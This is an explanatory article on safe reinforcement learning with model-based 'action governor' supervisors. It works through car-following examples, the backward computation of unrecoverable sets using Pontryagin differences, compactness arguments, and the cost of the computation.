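# Safe reinforcement learning with a model-based supervisor: computing safe states from forbidden regions

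## Why give a learner that explores a supervisor that knows the system?

Reinforcement learning is a way of building a controller by trial and error. An algorithm tries actions on a system, observes the results, and gradually favours the actions that turned out well. When the system is a car or a battery, some of these trials can wreck it. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to prevent that. One approach puts a second program, a supervisor, between the learning algorithm and the system. The supervisor has equations for how the system moves and a description of the states the system must never enter. It checks each action the algorithm proposes and changes any that could lead to one of those states. Engineers at the University of Michigan and the Ford Motor Company have developed this method since 2020 under the name *action governor*.

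### A car that learns to follow another car

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of adaptive cruise control, in which a car learns to follow the car in front at a sensible distance. The example is simple enough to introduce the field's basic terms.

The *state* is the set of numbers that describes the system at one moment. Here, those numbers are the gap between the cars, the difference between their speeds, and the speed of the following car. The *action* is what the controller chooses, which here is an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² every half second. After each action the learner receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. Li and colleagues based theirs on headway, the gap divided by the following car's speed, with a target of 1.5 seconds. Except at very low speeds, the reward is minus the square of the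 deviation from that target, so at 20 m/s a gap of 30 m gives a reward of 0 and a gap of 20 m gives −0.25. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and learning means improving the policy.

A good policy has to look further ahead than the next half second. The learner therefore tries to maximise the *discounted return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

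$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r(k)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps ahead (five seconds for this car) counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

Many algorithms, including the one in the cruise control example, estimate a *Q-value* for each pair of state and action. This is the return the learner can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. The learner revises the estimate for a pair it has tried by a formula of this kind:

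$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow \lambda\, Q(x,u) + (1-\lambda)\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(x',u') \right]$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the action, $x'$ is the next state, and $\lambda$ is the fraction of the old estimate that is kept. The bracketed term is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

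The estimates become reliable only if the learner tries a wide range of actions, including some that look poor, which is called *exploration*. A common rule is to take a random action with some small probability and the best-looking action otherwise. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a cart that learns to balance a pole. The random actions can spoil individual runs, and performance sometimes gets worse for a while during training, but without random actions the learner might never discover better ones.

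The learner is *model-free* because its update formula contains no mass, brake force or equation of motion. *Model-based* reinforcement learning usually refers to an algorithm that also uses a model of the system, typically learned from data, mainly to reduce the number of trials it needs. By contrast, engineers write the supervisor's model beforehand, and the supervisor uses it only to keep the system out of forbidden states.

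### Why a penalty cannot prevent the first collision

The headway reward penalizes a rear-end collision no more than following too far behind. At 20 m/s, a gap of zero and a gap of 60 m both score −2.25. The obvious fix is to subtract a large penalty, say 100, whenever the cars touch.

A collision penalty does not prevent the first collision, because no Q-value reflects the penalty until one happens. It cannot lower the estimate for "accelerate hard at a gap of 3 m" until the learner has done something similar and hit the car in front. Even then, the formula corrects only the last action before the crash. The real mistake may have come several seconds earlier, and it takes further updates to carry the lower value back to it. A neural network can speed this up by generalising between similar states, but it may generalise incorrectly. Raising the penalty from a hundred to a million would not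 change this order of events. Even a learner that has fully learned to avoid collisions will sometimes pick a random acceleration as long as it explores.

Li, Chu and Kalabić (2019), in *Dynamics-Enabled Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that the algorithm they used has to explore unsafely to learn to avoid doing so. Other model-free methods reduce the risk, for example by maximising the worst-case return or capping the expected amount of violation. They don't rule out violations, because the learner still finds out where the danger is by going there. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) found that, in the literature it covered, most model-based approaches came with strict guarantees, and model-free ones with probabilistic or confidence bounds.

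Roboticists commonly train a learner in a simulator, where it can crash safely. The policy then has to work on real hardware, which never behaves quite like the simulation, and it stops improving unless learning continues there. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints*, want learning to continue so that the policy can adapt as parts age and suffer damage. Learning on the machine itself requires a supervisor that steps in before a mistake. A person could do this, but Li, Chu and Kalabić thought human supervision impractical and error-prone because training takes so many episodes.

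### Why checking the next state is too late

A supervisor that predicted only the next state and blocked any action leading straight into the forbidden region, or *exclusion zone* $X_0$, would intervene too late for a car. The problem is easy to see in the car-following model from *Action Governor for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Non-Convex Constraints* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2020). The gap must never fall below 2 m, the car can brake or accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the controller acts every quarter of a second.

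Suppose the gap is 5 m and the car is closing at 4 m/s on a leader that holds its speed. The learner proposes full acceleration. A quarter of a second later the gap will be about 3.9 m, well outside the exclusion zone, so the simple check allows the action. But even full braking from the start would not have kept the car out of the zone. Losing 4 m/s of closing speed at 2 m/s² takes two seconds and uses 4 m of gap, and the zone is only 3 m away. After one second of full braking, the gap would be 2 m and the car would still be closing at 2 m/s.

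The distance needed grows with the square of the closing speed. With these brakes, a closing speed of 4 m/s requires 4 m, and 8 m/s requires 16 m. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the extreme case of a vehicle 2 m from a large wall at 100 km/h. It has not hit the wall yet, but no steering or braking can prevent the collision. He calls the set of all such states the region of inevitable collision. *Inevitable collision states*, a robotics paper, also defines these states for moving obstacles, taking into account the other car's motion as well as one's own.

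The supervisor therefore has to keep the system in the *safe set*, the states from which the available actions can avoid the exclusion zone $X_0$ forever. This set is smaller than the whole region outside $X_0$, and it is hard to find. LaValle warns that for robots in general there is no practical way to determine accurately which states are doomed. The action governor papers make the calculation manageable by using only linear or piecewise linear models and regions with flat sides.

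### Who needs to know what

The learner needs a reward and measurements of the state. The 2020 supervisor needs the current state too, as well as the dynamics, the limits on the action and the exclusion zone, which are all fixed in advance. The dynamics take the form of a linear rule, $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$. The robust 2021 version adds a *disturbance*, an unmeasured input that stays within known bounds. In the cruise control example, the disturbance is the lead car's acceleration, which can be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5 m/s².

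The safe set doesn't depend on the reward or the learning algorithm. An engineer can rewrite the reward to save fuel instead of holding a headway, or swap one learning algorithm for another, without recomputing the set. Weaker brakes or a larger minimum gap would require a new calculation. According to Li and colleagues' 2020 paper, only the system itself has to be linear and unchanging, so the controller above it can be nonlinear and can keep learning without anyone retuning the supervisor.

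A learner is useful even when the equations are known, because a model can be accurate enough to compute where a collision is avoidable but too crude to determine what good driving is. The cruise control model treats the lead driver's behavior as unknown within bounds. A supervisor should assume the worst within those bounds, but a policy that always did so would be too cautious, and a learner can pick up how lead cars actually behave. However, as Li and colleagues note in the 2021 paper, the quality of the learned policy depends heavily on the size of the safe region. Needlessly wide error bounds in the model shrink that region, and the learner cannot recover the options the supervisor then rules out.

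### One turn of the loop

At each time step, the learner reads the state and proposes an action. The supervisor uses its model to predict the next state. If that state lies in the safe set for every possible disturbance, the supervisor leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes an allowed action. In the action governor, this is the allowed action closest to the proposal. The learner then observes the new state and the reward, and updates its estimates.

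In one case, the 2020 car is at a gap of 6.5 m and closing at 4 m/s, and the learner proposes to coast. Coasting for a quarter of a second would leave a gap of 5.5 m at the same closing speed, but the car needs 6 m (4 m to match speeds and 2 m of minimum gap). The supervisor therefore brakes at about 1 m/s², roughly the mildest braking that still lets the car match speeds without going below the minimum gap. This correction is small but leaves almost no slack, so the car must then brake almost fully until the speeds match, whether the learner proposes it or the supervisor imposes it.

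This check, like the simple one, looks only one step ahead. That is enough because every state in the safe set has at least one action that leads to another state in the set, so if an allowed action exists now, one will exist at every later step. Control engineers call this *recursive feasibility*. It holds only if the system starts inside the safe set and the model, with its disturbance bounds, covers what the real system does.

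Designs differ in what the learner records after the supervisor corrects an action. In the 2021 algorithm, the learner stores the action it proposed with the reward earned by the action that was applied, so its data doesn't show that the action was changed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares treating the same safeguard as part of the environment with treating it as part of the policy, and the choice affects what the learner learns.

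### Where the method came from

The supervisor developed from the *reference governor*, an add-on for a system that already has a good controller. Such a controller pursues a target, and a sudden large change of target can push the system past its limits on the way. *Integrated Adaptive Control and Reference Governors for Constrained Systems with State-Dependent Uncertainties* (2022) likens the reference governor to a pre-filter that passes on a modified target to avoid the violation. The governor tests a candidate target by predicting the response with that target held constant, as *Constraint Enforcement via Reference Governor in Dynamic Mode Adaptive Control* (2026) explains. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhaojian Li, Kalabić and Chu applied these methods to learning. They used a constraint-admissible set, built from knowledge of the system, to regulate the learner's exploratory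 actions, and penalised the learner for each correction. Their 2019 sequel made the set less conservative, allowed for worst-case and random disturbances together, and added a penalty for the effort needed to stay within the limits. Its learner only adjusted a system that a fixed controller had already stabilised. Nan Li and colleagues removed that condition in 2020 with the action governor, which changes the controller's output directly and does not hold future actions constant in its predictions. It also handles an exclusion zone in the middle of the state space, such as an obstacle that a robot must drive around. In 2021, Yutong Li, Nan Li and their colleagues extended it to bounded disturbances and to exclusion zones made of several *polytopes*, bounded regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and combined it with a reinforcement learner. The 2022 action governor paper extended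 it to systems that switch between several linear models and whose parameters engineers know only within a range.

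## How is a forbidden region turned into a set of safe states?

The calculation runs backwards from failure. It starts with the exclusion zone and adds every state from which all available actions lead into the zone. Then it adds every state from which all actions lead into the enlarged set, and so on. The states that this process never reaches make up the safe set. Li and colleagues worked this out in their 2020 paper for a linear model without disturbances:

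$$x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), \qquad u(k) \in U$$

The matrix $A$ gives the next state when the action is zero, and $B$ gives the shift that an action adds. $U$ is the set of available actions, a polytope that includes its own boundary. In the paper's car-following model, the state consists of the gap $s$ and the relative speed $v$, which is the leader's speed minus the follower's. A car closing at 4 m/s therefore has $v = -4$. The action $u$ is the follower's acceleration, between −2 and 2 m/s², and a step of 0.25 s gives

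$$s' = s + 0.25\,v - 0.03125\,u, \qquad v' = v - 0.25\,u$$

The exclusion zone is an open polytope, $X_0 = \{x : Gx < g\}$, where each row of $G$ and $g$ gives one linear inequality. "Open" means that the inequalities are strict, so a state exactly on the boundary, such as a gap of 2 m for the car, is still allowed. The car's zone, $s < 2$, is unbounded, so Li and colleagues bound it by adding very distant limits on gap and speed, which don't affect ordinary driving states.

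Li and colleagues do the calculation on the forbidden states and take the complement at the end to get the set of safe states. They do this because of the shapes involved. A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. An obstacle in the form of a polytope is convex and bounded, but the space around it is neither, since a line between two points on opposite sides runs through the obstacle. Most earlier work on safe sets assumed that the allowed region was bounded and convex.

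### Stepping backwards

The unrecoverable set $X_k$ holds the states from which the system can't be kept out of the zone over the next $k$ steps. Each set follows from the one before:

$$X_k = X_0 \cup \{x : Ax + Bu \in X_{k-1} \text{ for every } u \in U\}$$

A state joins the set of unsafe states only if every one of its actions is bad.

Each set contains the one before it. $X_1$ contains $X_0$ by definition, and if $X_{k-1}$ contains $X_{k-2}$, any state that met the condition for $X_{k-1}$ also meets it for $X_k$. The condition in the 2020 paper uses the union of all the earlier sets, but the latest set is enough because the sets are nested.

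The formula covers only one step, but induction on $k$ shows that $X_k$ is the set of states from which no sequence of $k$ actions avoids the zone. For $k=1$ this is the definition. Suppose it is true for $k-1$. If a state outside the zone is in $X_k$, any first action leads into $X_{k-1}$, and from there the remaining $k-1$ actions cannot avoid the zone. Conversely, if no sequence of $k$ actions from a state outside the zone avoids it, then after any first action, no sequence of $k-1$ actions avoids it either. The next state is therefore always in $X_{k-1}$, which is the condition for the original state to be in $X_k$.

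### Growing and shrinking sets

To compute $X_k$, one has to check infinitely many actions at once. Two operations on sets make this possible.

The *Minkowski sum* $P \oplus Q$ is the set of all points obtained by adding a point of $P$ to a point of $Q$. If $P$ is a shape on the floor and $Q$ is a round paintbrush, the sum is the area painted when the centre of the brush visits every point of the shape. For intervals, $[0,10] \oplus [-1,1] = [-1,11]$.

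The *Pontryagin difference* $P \sim Q$ is the set of points $z$ for which $z + q$ lies in $P$ for every $q$ in $Q$. If $P$ is a room and $Q$ is a table that can't be rotated, the difference is the set of positions for the table's centre that keep the whole table inside the room. For intervals, $[0,10] \sim [-1,1] = [1,9]$. The Minkowski sum of $P \sim Q$ and $Q$ can be smaller than $P$. For example, if the room has an alcove narrower than the table, no permitted position of the table covers any of the alcove, so the sum leaves it out.

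Now write $BU$ for the set of all shifts that the available actions can produce. The state $Ax$ is where the system would go with no action, and the possible next states are $Ax$ plus everything in $BU$. They all lie in $X_{k-1}$ exactly when $Ax$ lies in $X_{k-1} \sim BU$, so the recursion becomes

$$X_k = X_0 \cup \{x : Ax \in X_{k-1} \sim BU\}$$

In the car's case, $BU$ is a short line segment. Full braking adds 0.0625 m to the gap and 0.5 m/s to the relative speed, full acceleration subtracts the same amounts, and the other actions fall in between. The "table" is this segment, and the "room" is the set of states already known to be unrecoverable. If the whole segment fits in the room, nothing the car does in the next quarter of a second will help. (With disturbances, the 2021 version first enlarges the room by a Minkowski sum, since a disturbance may push the car into it.)

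### The car by hand

Li and colleagues plot the final unrecoverable set for this model but give no numbers. The values below were calculated by hand from their equations, leaving out the distant limits on gap and speed.

Start with $X_0$, the states with $s < 2$. Of all the actions, full braking leaves both the largest gap and the lowest closing speed, so a state is lost if full braking fails. After one step of full braking the gap is $s + 0.25v + 0.0625$. Requiring this to be below 2 gives the new part of $X_1$:

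$$s + 0.25\,v < 1.9375$$

At a closing speed of 4 m/s ($v=-4$), this means $s < 2.9375$. A car at 2.9 m is still outside the exclusion zone, but it will enter within a quarter of a second whatever action is taken.

For $X_2$, brake fully once and ask whether the result is in $X_1$. The new gap is $s + 0.25v + 0.0625$ and the new relative speed is $v + 0.5$. Putting these into the inequality for $X_1$ gives

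$$(s + 0.25\,v + 0.0625) + 0.25\,(v + 0.5) < 1.9375$$

which simplifies to $s + 0.5v < 1.75$. At 4 m/s, the minimum gap is now 3.75 m. Repeating the substitution produces one new inequality at each step, and the $j$-th is

$$s + \frac{j}{4}\,v < 2 - \frac{j^2}{16}$$

This describes the states in which $j$ steps of full braking leave the gap below 2 m. A state is in $X_k$ if it satisfies any of the inequalities from $j=0$ to $j=k$. The smallest gap that is still outside $X_k$ then depends on the closing speed as follows, rounded to the nearest centimetre:

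| Closing speed | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_4$ | $X_6$ | $X_8$ | $X_{12}$ | $X_{16}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.44 m | 2.75 m | 3.00 m | 3.00 m | 3.00 m | 3.00 m | 3.00 m |
| 4 m/s | 2.94 m | 3.75 m | 5.00 m | 5.75 m | 6.00 m | 6.00 m | 6.00 m |
| 8 m/s | 3.94 m | 5.75 m | 9.00 m | 11.75 m | 14.00 m | 17.00 m | 18.00 m |

At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the smallest safe gap stays at 6 m from $X_8$ onwards. Matching speeds takes two seconds of braking, or eight steps, and the gap then starts to widen, so computing further steps does not increase the gap required. At 8 m/s, matching speeds takes sixteen steps. No single $k$ is enough for every possible closing speed, so stopping the recursion early needs a separate justification.

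The car in the earlier example, at a gap of 5 m and closing at 4 m/s, is outside $X_4$ because four steps of full braking would leave a gap of exactly 2 m, which is allowed. It is inside $X_5$ because a fifth step would reduce the gap to about 1.56 m. A supervisor that checked only four steps ahead would have accepted this state.

By contrast, a car at exactly 6 m and the same closing speed is on the edge of the safe set. If it brakes fully, a quarter of a second later the gap is 5.0625 m and the closing speed is 3.5 m/s. That is the minimum gap at that speed, so the car is still on the edge. Full braking is the only action that keeps it in the safe set. Coasting would take it to 5 m and 4 m/s, the lost state of the previous paragraph.

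### From k steps to forever

The sets $X_0, X_1, X_2, \ldots$ grow towards a limit, the union of all of them, written $X_\infty$. The safe set is everything else:

$$X_{\text{safe}} = \mathbb{R}^n \setminus X_\infty$$

For the car these are the states that satisfy none of the inequalities above, for any $j$.

Recursive feasibility requires every safe state to have an action that leads to another safe state. The natural proof is by contradiction. Suppose every action from a safe state $x$ leads into $X_\infty$. Then each action $u$ leads into some $X_k$, where $k$ may depend on $u$. If a single $K$ is large enough for all actions, then every action from $x$ leads into $X_K$, so $x$ belongs to $X_{K+1}$ by the recursion and is not safe, which is a contradiction. This proof requires such a $K$ to exist.

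Without such a $K$, the argument fails. Suppose every action from some state ends in a crash, but one action delays it by ten steps, another by a thousand, another by a million, with no longest delay. This state belongs to none of the $X_k$, because for any number of steps, some action survives that long. It would therefore count as safe under the definition, even though every action from it leads to an unsafe state.

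The 2020 paper rules this out with a lemma in its appendix. For an increasing sequence of sets $X_k$ and an arbitrary set $U$, the lemma claims that

$$\Big(\bigcup_{k=0}^{\infty} X_k\Big) \sim U = \bigcup_{k=0}^{\infty} \left(X_k \sim U\right)$$

The lemma is false as stated. Let $X_k$ be the numbers from 1 to $k$ (with $X_0$ empty), and let $U$ be the set of all positive whole numbers, which is also the union of the $X_k$. Adding any member of $U$ to 0 gives a positive whole number, so 0 belongs to the left side. The right side is empty, because a finite set $X_k$ cannot contain infinitely many shifts of the same point. The proof in the appendix correctly shows that the two sides agree whenever the union stops at a finite $k$. It then takes the limit and assumes that the limit of the left sides is the difference computed with the full union, which is what the lemma was meant to establish.

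The result about the safe set still holds, because the paper's assumptions include the conditions missing from the lemma. $U$ is closed and bounded, or *compact*, and the sets $X_k$ are all open. $X_0$ is open because its inequalities are strict. If $X_{k-1}$ is open and contains all the possible next states from $x$, those next states stay at least some positive distance from the edge of $X_{k-1}$, because they form a compact set. They therefore all remain inside $X_{k-1}$ when $x$ moves very slightly, so $X_k$ is open too.

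The missing $K$ follows from a standard theorem, which says that if a collection of open sets covers a compact set, finitely many of them cover it. The possible next states from $x$ form a compact set, and by assumption the open sets $X_0, X_1, X_2, \ldots$ cover it, so finitely many of them are enough. Because the sets are nested, the largest of these contains every possible next state, and $K$ is its index.

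This is an old problem in control theory. Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite Time Reachability*, studied how to keep an uncertain system inside a given region forever. He applied the same backward step to the allowed region, repeatedly removing the states from which no control can keep the system in the remaining set for one more step. With a one-dimensional example, he showed that the limit of this process can be larger than the set of states from which the system can stay in the region forever. From the extra states, the system can stay in the region for any number of steps fixed in advance, but the right first action may depend on that number. He proved that the two sets are equal under a compactness assumption.

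His assumption concerns pairs of states and actions, and it fails for the unbounded space around an obstacle. The argument above needs only a weaker assumption, that the actions available at a single state form a compact set. In their 2022 paper on switching systems, Li and colleagues stated the requirement explicitly as a condition on the sets. They noted that it does not always hold and that compactness is sufficient for it.

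Control engineers call a set *controlled invariant* if every state in it has an action that keeps the system inside. *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) relaxes this requirement by letting the system leave the set temporarily, as long as a backup controller satisfies the constraints while the system is outside and brings it back.

### Why no larger set would do

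$X_{\text{safe}}$ is the largest safe set possible for the given model, action limits and exclusion zone, so no other safe set would leave the learner more options. Every state outside $X_{\text{safe}}$ belongs to some $X_k$, and from there every sequence of actions enters the exclusion zone within $k$ steps, so no controller can prevent it. Li and colleagues make the same point in the 2021 paper, where they call the safe set maximal.

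For the car closing at 4 m/s, a rule requiring a gap of 5.9 m instead of 6 m would be wrong, because the gap would fall to 1.9 m even under full braking.

In robotics and applied mathematics, this set is also called the *viability kernel*. *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2019) defines it as the states from which at least one trajectory satisfies the motion constraints forever. If the only constraint is to avoid collisions, the states outside the kernel are LaValle's region of inevitable collision. Bouguerra and colleagues prefer the viability framework because it also covers other motion constraints.

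The 2020 paper describes its safe set only as similar to the viability kernel. By the compactness argument, the two sets are the same for a system observed at discrete steps. $X_{\text{safe}}$ contains exactly the states from which some trajectory avoids the forbidden region forever.

Methods differ in how they compute this set. According to Li and colleagues, the method of Bouguerra and colleagues works with finitely many states and actions, laying a grid over continuous ones if necessary. *Computing an Inner and an Outer Approximation of the Viability Kernel* uses interval analysis, which calculates with ranges of numbers instead of single values. The method encloses the kernel between an inner set, whose states are all certainly viable, and an outer set, which contains every viable state. The paper's software handles any problem with a two-dimensional state. The action governor recursion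 needs no grid, because linear dynamics and flat-sided sets let it work with whole regions at once.

### The algorithm, line by line

A computer needs a finite description of $X_{k-1}$, so the 2020 paper represents the set as a finite union of polytopes. Even when $X_0$ is a single polytope, the later sets usually need several. The car's $X_8$ has nine pieces, one for each inequality from $j=0$ to $j=8$.

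The Pontryagin difference is harder to compute for a union of pieces than for a single convex polytope. For a single polytope, each face moves inward by the largest shift that $BU$ can produce in that direction, which is how 2 became 1.9375 in the car example. For a union, shrinking each piece separately can give the wrong answer, because the possible next states may lie partly in one piece and partly in another, and so fit into the union without fitting into either piece.

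The car avoids this problem because full braking is the best response to every piece. In the paper's other example, no single response is best for every piece. A robot drives towards a diamond-shaped obstacle and can accelerate in two directions. Near the obstacle, steering left might lead into one unrecoverable piece and steering right into another. Shrinking the pieces separately would then fail to detect that the robot can no longer avoid the obstacle.

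Algorithm 1 avoids this problem in six lines. A made-up one-dimensional example shows what each line does. Let $X_{k-1}$ consist of the open intervals $(0,3)$, $(2,5)$ and $(6,10)$, and let the actions shift the state by any amount from −1 to 1.

| Line | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\mathcal{H}$ = convex hull of $X_{k-1}$ | $(0,10)$ |
| 2 | $\mathcal{D} = \mathcal{H} \sim BU$ | $(1,9)$ |
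| 3 | $\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{H} \setminus X_{k-1}$ | $[5,6]$ |
| 4 | $\mathcal{F} = \mathcal{E} \oplus (-BU)$ | $[4,7]$ |
| 5 | $\mathcal{G} = \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{F}$ | $(1,4) \cup (7,9)$ |
| 6 | $X_k = X_0 \cup A^{-1}\mathcal{G}$ | $X_0$ and all states with $Ax$ in $\mathcal{G}$ |

Line 1 takes the *convex hull*, the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. The hull is a single polytope, so line 2 can shrink it by moving its faces. The result, $(1,9)$, contains the points from which every action keeps the system inside the hull.

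But the hull also covers the gaps between the pieces, which are outside $X_{k-1}$. For example, an action of zero from 5.5 stays in the gap between 5 and 6. Line 3 finds the gaps by subtracting the pieces from the hull. Line 4 finds every point from which some action reaches a gap. It uses a minus sign because if $z + b$ is in a gap, then $z$ is a gap point minus $b$. Line 5 removes these points, leaving those from which every action ends in $X_{k-1}$.

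Shrinking the three intervals separately would have produced $(1,2)$, $(3,4)$ and $(7,9)$. The points from 2 to 3 would be missing, and the supervisor would wrongly treat them as recoverable. From 2.5, for example, the actions reach everything between 1.5 and 3.5, which fits inside the first two intervals together but not inside either alone. Stopping after line 2 would have wrongly treated the points between 4 and 7 that have an escape as unrecoverable.

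Lines 3 to 5 work because the Minkowski sum does distribute over unions. A point can reach the union of several gaps exactly when it can reach at least one of them, so the algorithm can enlarge each gap separately and take the union of the results.

Set subtraction increases the number of polytopes. To subtract a polytope from a larger region, the algorithm can go through the polytope's faces in turn. The first new piece lies beyond the first face, the second lies inside the first face and beyond the second, and so on. Cutting a diamond out of the middle of a square this way leaves four pieces. If $X_{k-1}$ has many polytopes, the algorithm has to subtract each of them from all the remaining pieces. In *Polytopic Computations in Constrained Optimal Control*, Baotić examines how much computation this operation takes. He calls it the regiondiff problem, and algorithms for constrained control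 use it very often. Li and colleagues use the Multi-Parametric Toolbox, a software library for calculations with polytopes, for the set operations. For linear systems, Fang and colleagues later built a set that takes less computation and avoids these unions of polytopes, but it handles only convex constraints, so it cannot represent the space around an obstacle.

Line 6 moves from the state $Ax$ back to $x$, the state one step earlier. For this step, the paper assumes that $A$ is invertible, meaning that no two states lead to the same next state when the action is zero. Each bounded piece of $\mathcal{G}$ then corresponds to exactly one bounded piece of earlier states, with the same number of faces. The new set is again a finite list of polytopes, so the next round can start from it.

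If $A$ is not invertible, the earlier states still satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, but they can form an unbounded strip instead of a polytope. Li and colleagues say that $A$ is typically invertible for practical systems, for instance when the model comes from sampling a continuous motion. Such a motion can be traced backwards in time, which gives the inverse.

The inverse of $A$ may not exist if the controller's commands arrive late. Suppose the car's brakes respond one step after the command. The state then needs a third entry for the waiting command, and each step overwrites this entry with the new command. Different combinations of gap, speed and waiting command can now lead to the same next state, so $A$ has no inverse. Adding the known limits on the waiting command would make the strip bounded again. The 2022 method does not need the inverse. It collects all pairs of states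 and actions that lead to a safe state, then drops the action from each pair, which leaves the states that have at least one such action.

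## What can be done when the full safe set is too expensive to compute?

The backward recursion produces the largest safe set if a computer can finish it. The car-following model is an easy case. If the closing speed never exceeds 30 m/s, 60 passes are enough and the unrecoverable set has 61 pieces. With more state variables and more complicated obstacles, there can be too many pieces to compute. Engineers then settle for a smaller safe set that takes less computation, usually one built around a controller they already have. The guarantee stays the same, but the learner has fewer actions to choose from.

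### Why the number of pieces grows

Set subtraction cuts a region along the faces of whatever it removes. In a space of $n$ dimensions, $N$ flat cuts make at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{N}{i}$$

pieces. For twenty cuts this is 211 pieces in a plane, 6,196 in four dimensions and 60,460 in six. These are ceilings, and the car stays far below them. But the algorithm subtracts twice in each pass, and the pieces left over from one pass supply the cuts for the next. A long list of pieces also slows the supervisor while it runs, because it has to keep the next state out of every one of them.

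Projection, which removes a variable from a set of inequalities, has a similar problem. The 2022 method of Li and colleagues needs it to remove the action from each state-action pair. The textbook procedure, Fourier–Motzkin elimination, combines every inequality that bounds the variable from above with every one that bounds it from below, so ten of each kind become 100. Eliminating a second variable can turn those 100 into 2,500. Most may be redundant, but finding out which ones takes more computation.

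The published examples are small. In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues computed unrecoverable sets for the car, with two state variables, and for the robot, with four, but gave no computing times. The 2021 cruise control model has three state variables. In *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems*, Rungger and Tabuada (2016) described computing the largest robust controlled invariant set as an open problem for most types of constraints, including unions of polytopes. Even if a computer can complete each pass of the calculation, the passes may never reach the limit.

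Stopping early saves computation, but the supervisor may then accept states from which a violation can no longer be avoided, like the car at a gap of 5 m that $X_4$ leaves out. Rungger and Tabuada likewise object that, in general, no controller derived from an intermediate set of this kind of iteration is guaranteed to keep the system within its constraints forever. The 2020 action governor paper permits stopping at $X_k$ if the system, starting from the zero state, can never reach a state that is in $X_\infty$ but not in $X_k$. Checking this requires either $X_\infty$ or a separate argument, such as the limit on closing speed above.

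### Building the set around a controller

Suppose engineers already have a controller that steers the system to a target $v$ and keeps it there, for example $u = Kx + Lv$ with fixed matrices $K$ and $L$. As long as the target stays constant and there are no disturbances, the current state determines the system's future trajectory. The computer then only has to check whether that trajectory breaks a constraint, instead of considering every possible action.

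Let $y$ be the list of quantities that have limits, such as the gap and the acceleration, and let the polytope $Y$ contain their allowed values. The *maximal output-admissible set* consists of the pairs of state and target that never cause a violation:

$$O_\infty = \{(x,v) : y(t) \in Y \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \text{ with } v \text{ constant}\}$$

With the controller in place, the system follows $x(t+1) = \tilde{A}x(t) + \tilde{B}v$, where $\tilde{A} = A + BK$ and $\tilde{B} = BL$, so the output $t$ steps ahead is a linear function of the present state and the target $v$. Each step adds one linear inequality for every face of $Y$. The state-target pairs that satisfy all of these inequalities form a single convex set, so the computation requires no unions or set subtractions.

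There are still infinitely many steps. But the controller is stabilising, so the influence of the starting state fades, and the later inequalities depend almost entirely on where the system settles. If the settled output must lie inside $Y$ by a small margin, then under mild conditions the inequalities from finitely many steps imply all the rest.

Bounded disturbances only tighten the inequalities. Take a system with $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + w(t)$, where $w$ lies between −1 and 1 and $x$ must stay between −10 and 10. Disturbances can shift the state by up to 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and never by more than 2. The state predicted without disturbances must therefore stay between −9 and 9 after one step, then within ±8.5, then ±8.25, and so on down to ±8. In general, the computer shrinks $Y$ at each step to the points that would stay in $Y$ whatever the disturbances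 could have added by then. This smaller set is called a Pontryagin difference.

Uncertainty about the matrix $\tilde{A}$ is harder to handle. If the matrix can change at every step, each possible sequence of matrices gives its own inequalities, and a continuous range of matrices gives infinitely many. *Computation of Maximal Admissible Robust Positive Invariant Sets for Linear Systems* (2024) describes the direct calculation as intractable for this reason. It also notes that the allowance for disturbances may leave no admissible states, so an engineer has to check first that the set isn't empty.

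### What the learner loses

The set $O_\infty$ leaves out every state from which the system can stay safe only by departing from the fixed controller. One example is the car at a gap of 6 m, closing at 4 m/s, which needs eight steps of full braking at 2 m/s².

Suppose the car's controller sets the acceleration to $0.5\,(s - v_{\text{target}}) + v$, where $s$ is the gap, $v_{\text{target}}$ the target gap and $v$ the relative speed. To get −2 m/s² at the first step, the target has to be exactly 2 m. A larger target would require more braking than the car can produce, and a smaller one would brake too little. A quarter of a second later, the gap is 5.0625 m and the relative speed is −3.5 m/s, so the controller commands −1.97 m/s². This is slightly too weak, and the gap will fall below 2 m. The state is therefore outside $O_\infty$ for every constant target.

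A reference governor cannot avoid this restriction because it can change only the target. Li and colleagues (2021) point out that a learner behind a reference governor can therefore train only as a high-level planner, not as the low-level controller.

Li and colleagues compared the two supervisors in the 2020 paper by simulating the car from a gap of 18 m and a closing speed of 4 m/s. The underlying controller aimed for a gap of 2.5 m and ignored the limits on gap and acceleration. With either supervisor, the car respected both limits and settled at 2.5 m, but it got there faster with the action governor. The action governor allowed a strictly larger region of states, and for part of the approach the car moved along the boundary of the unrecoverable set. This was one run without disturbances, and a target only half a metre from the limit favours a supervisor that lets the car move along that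 boundary. The time saved also depends on the starting point, unlike the difference in size between the regions.

### Adding planned actions to the state

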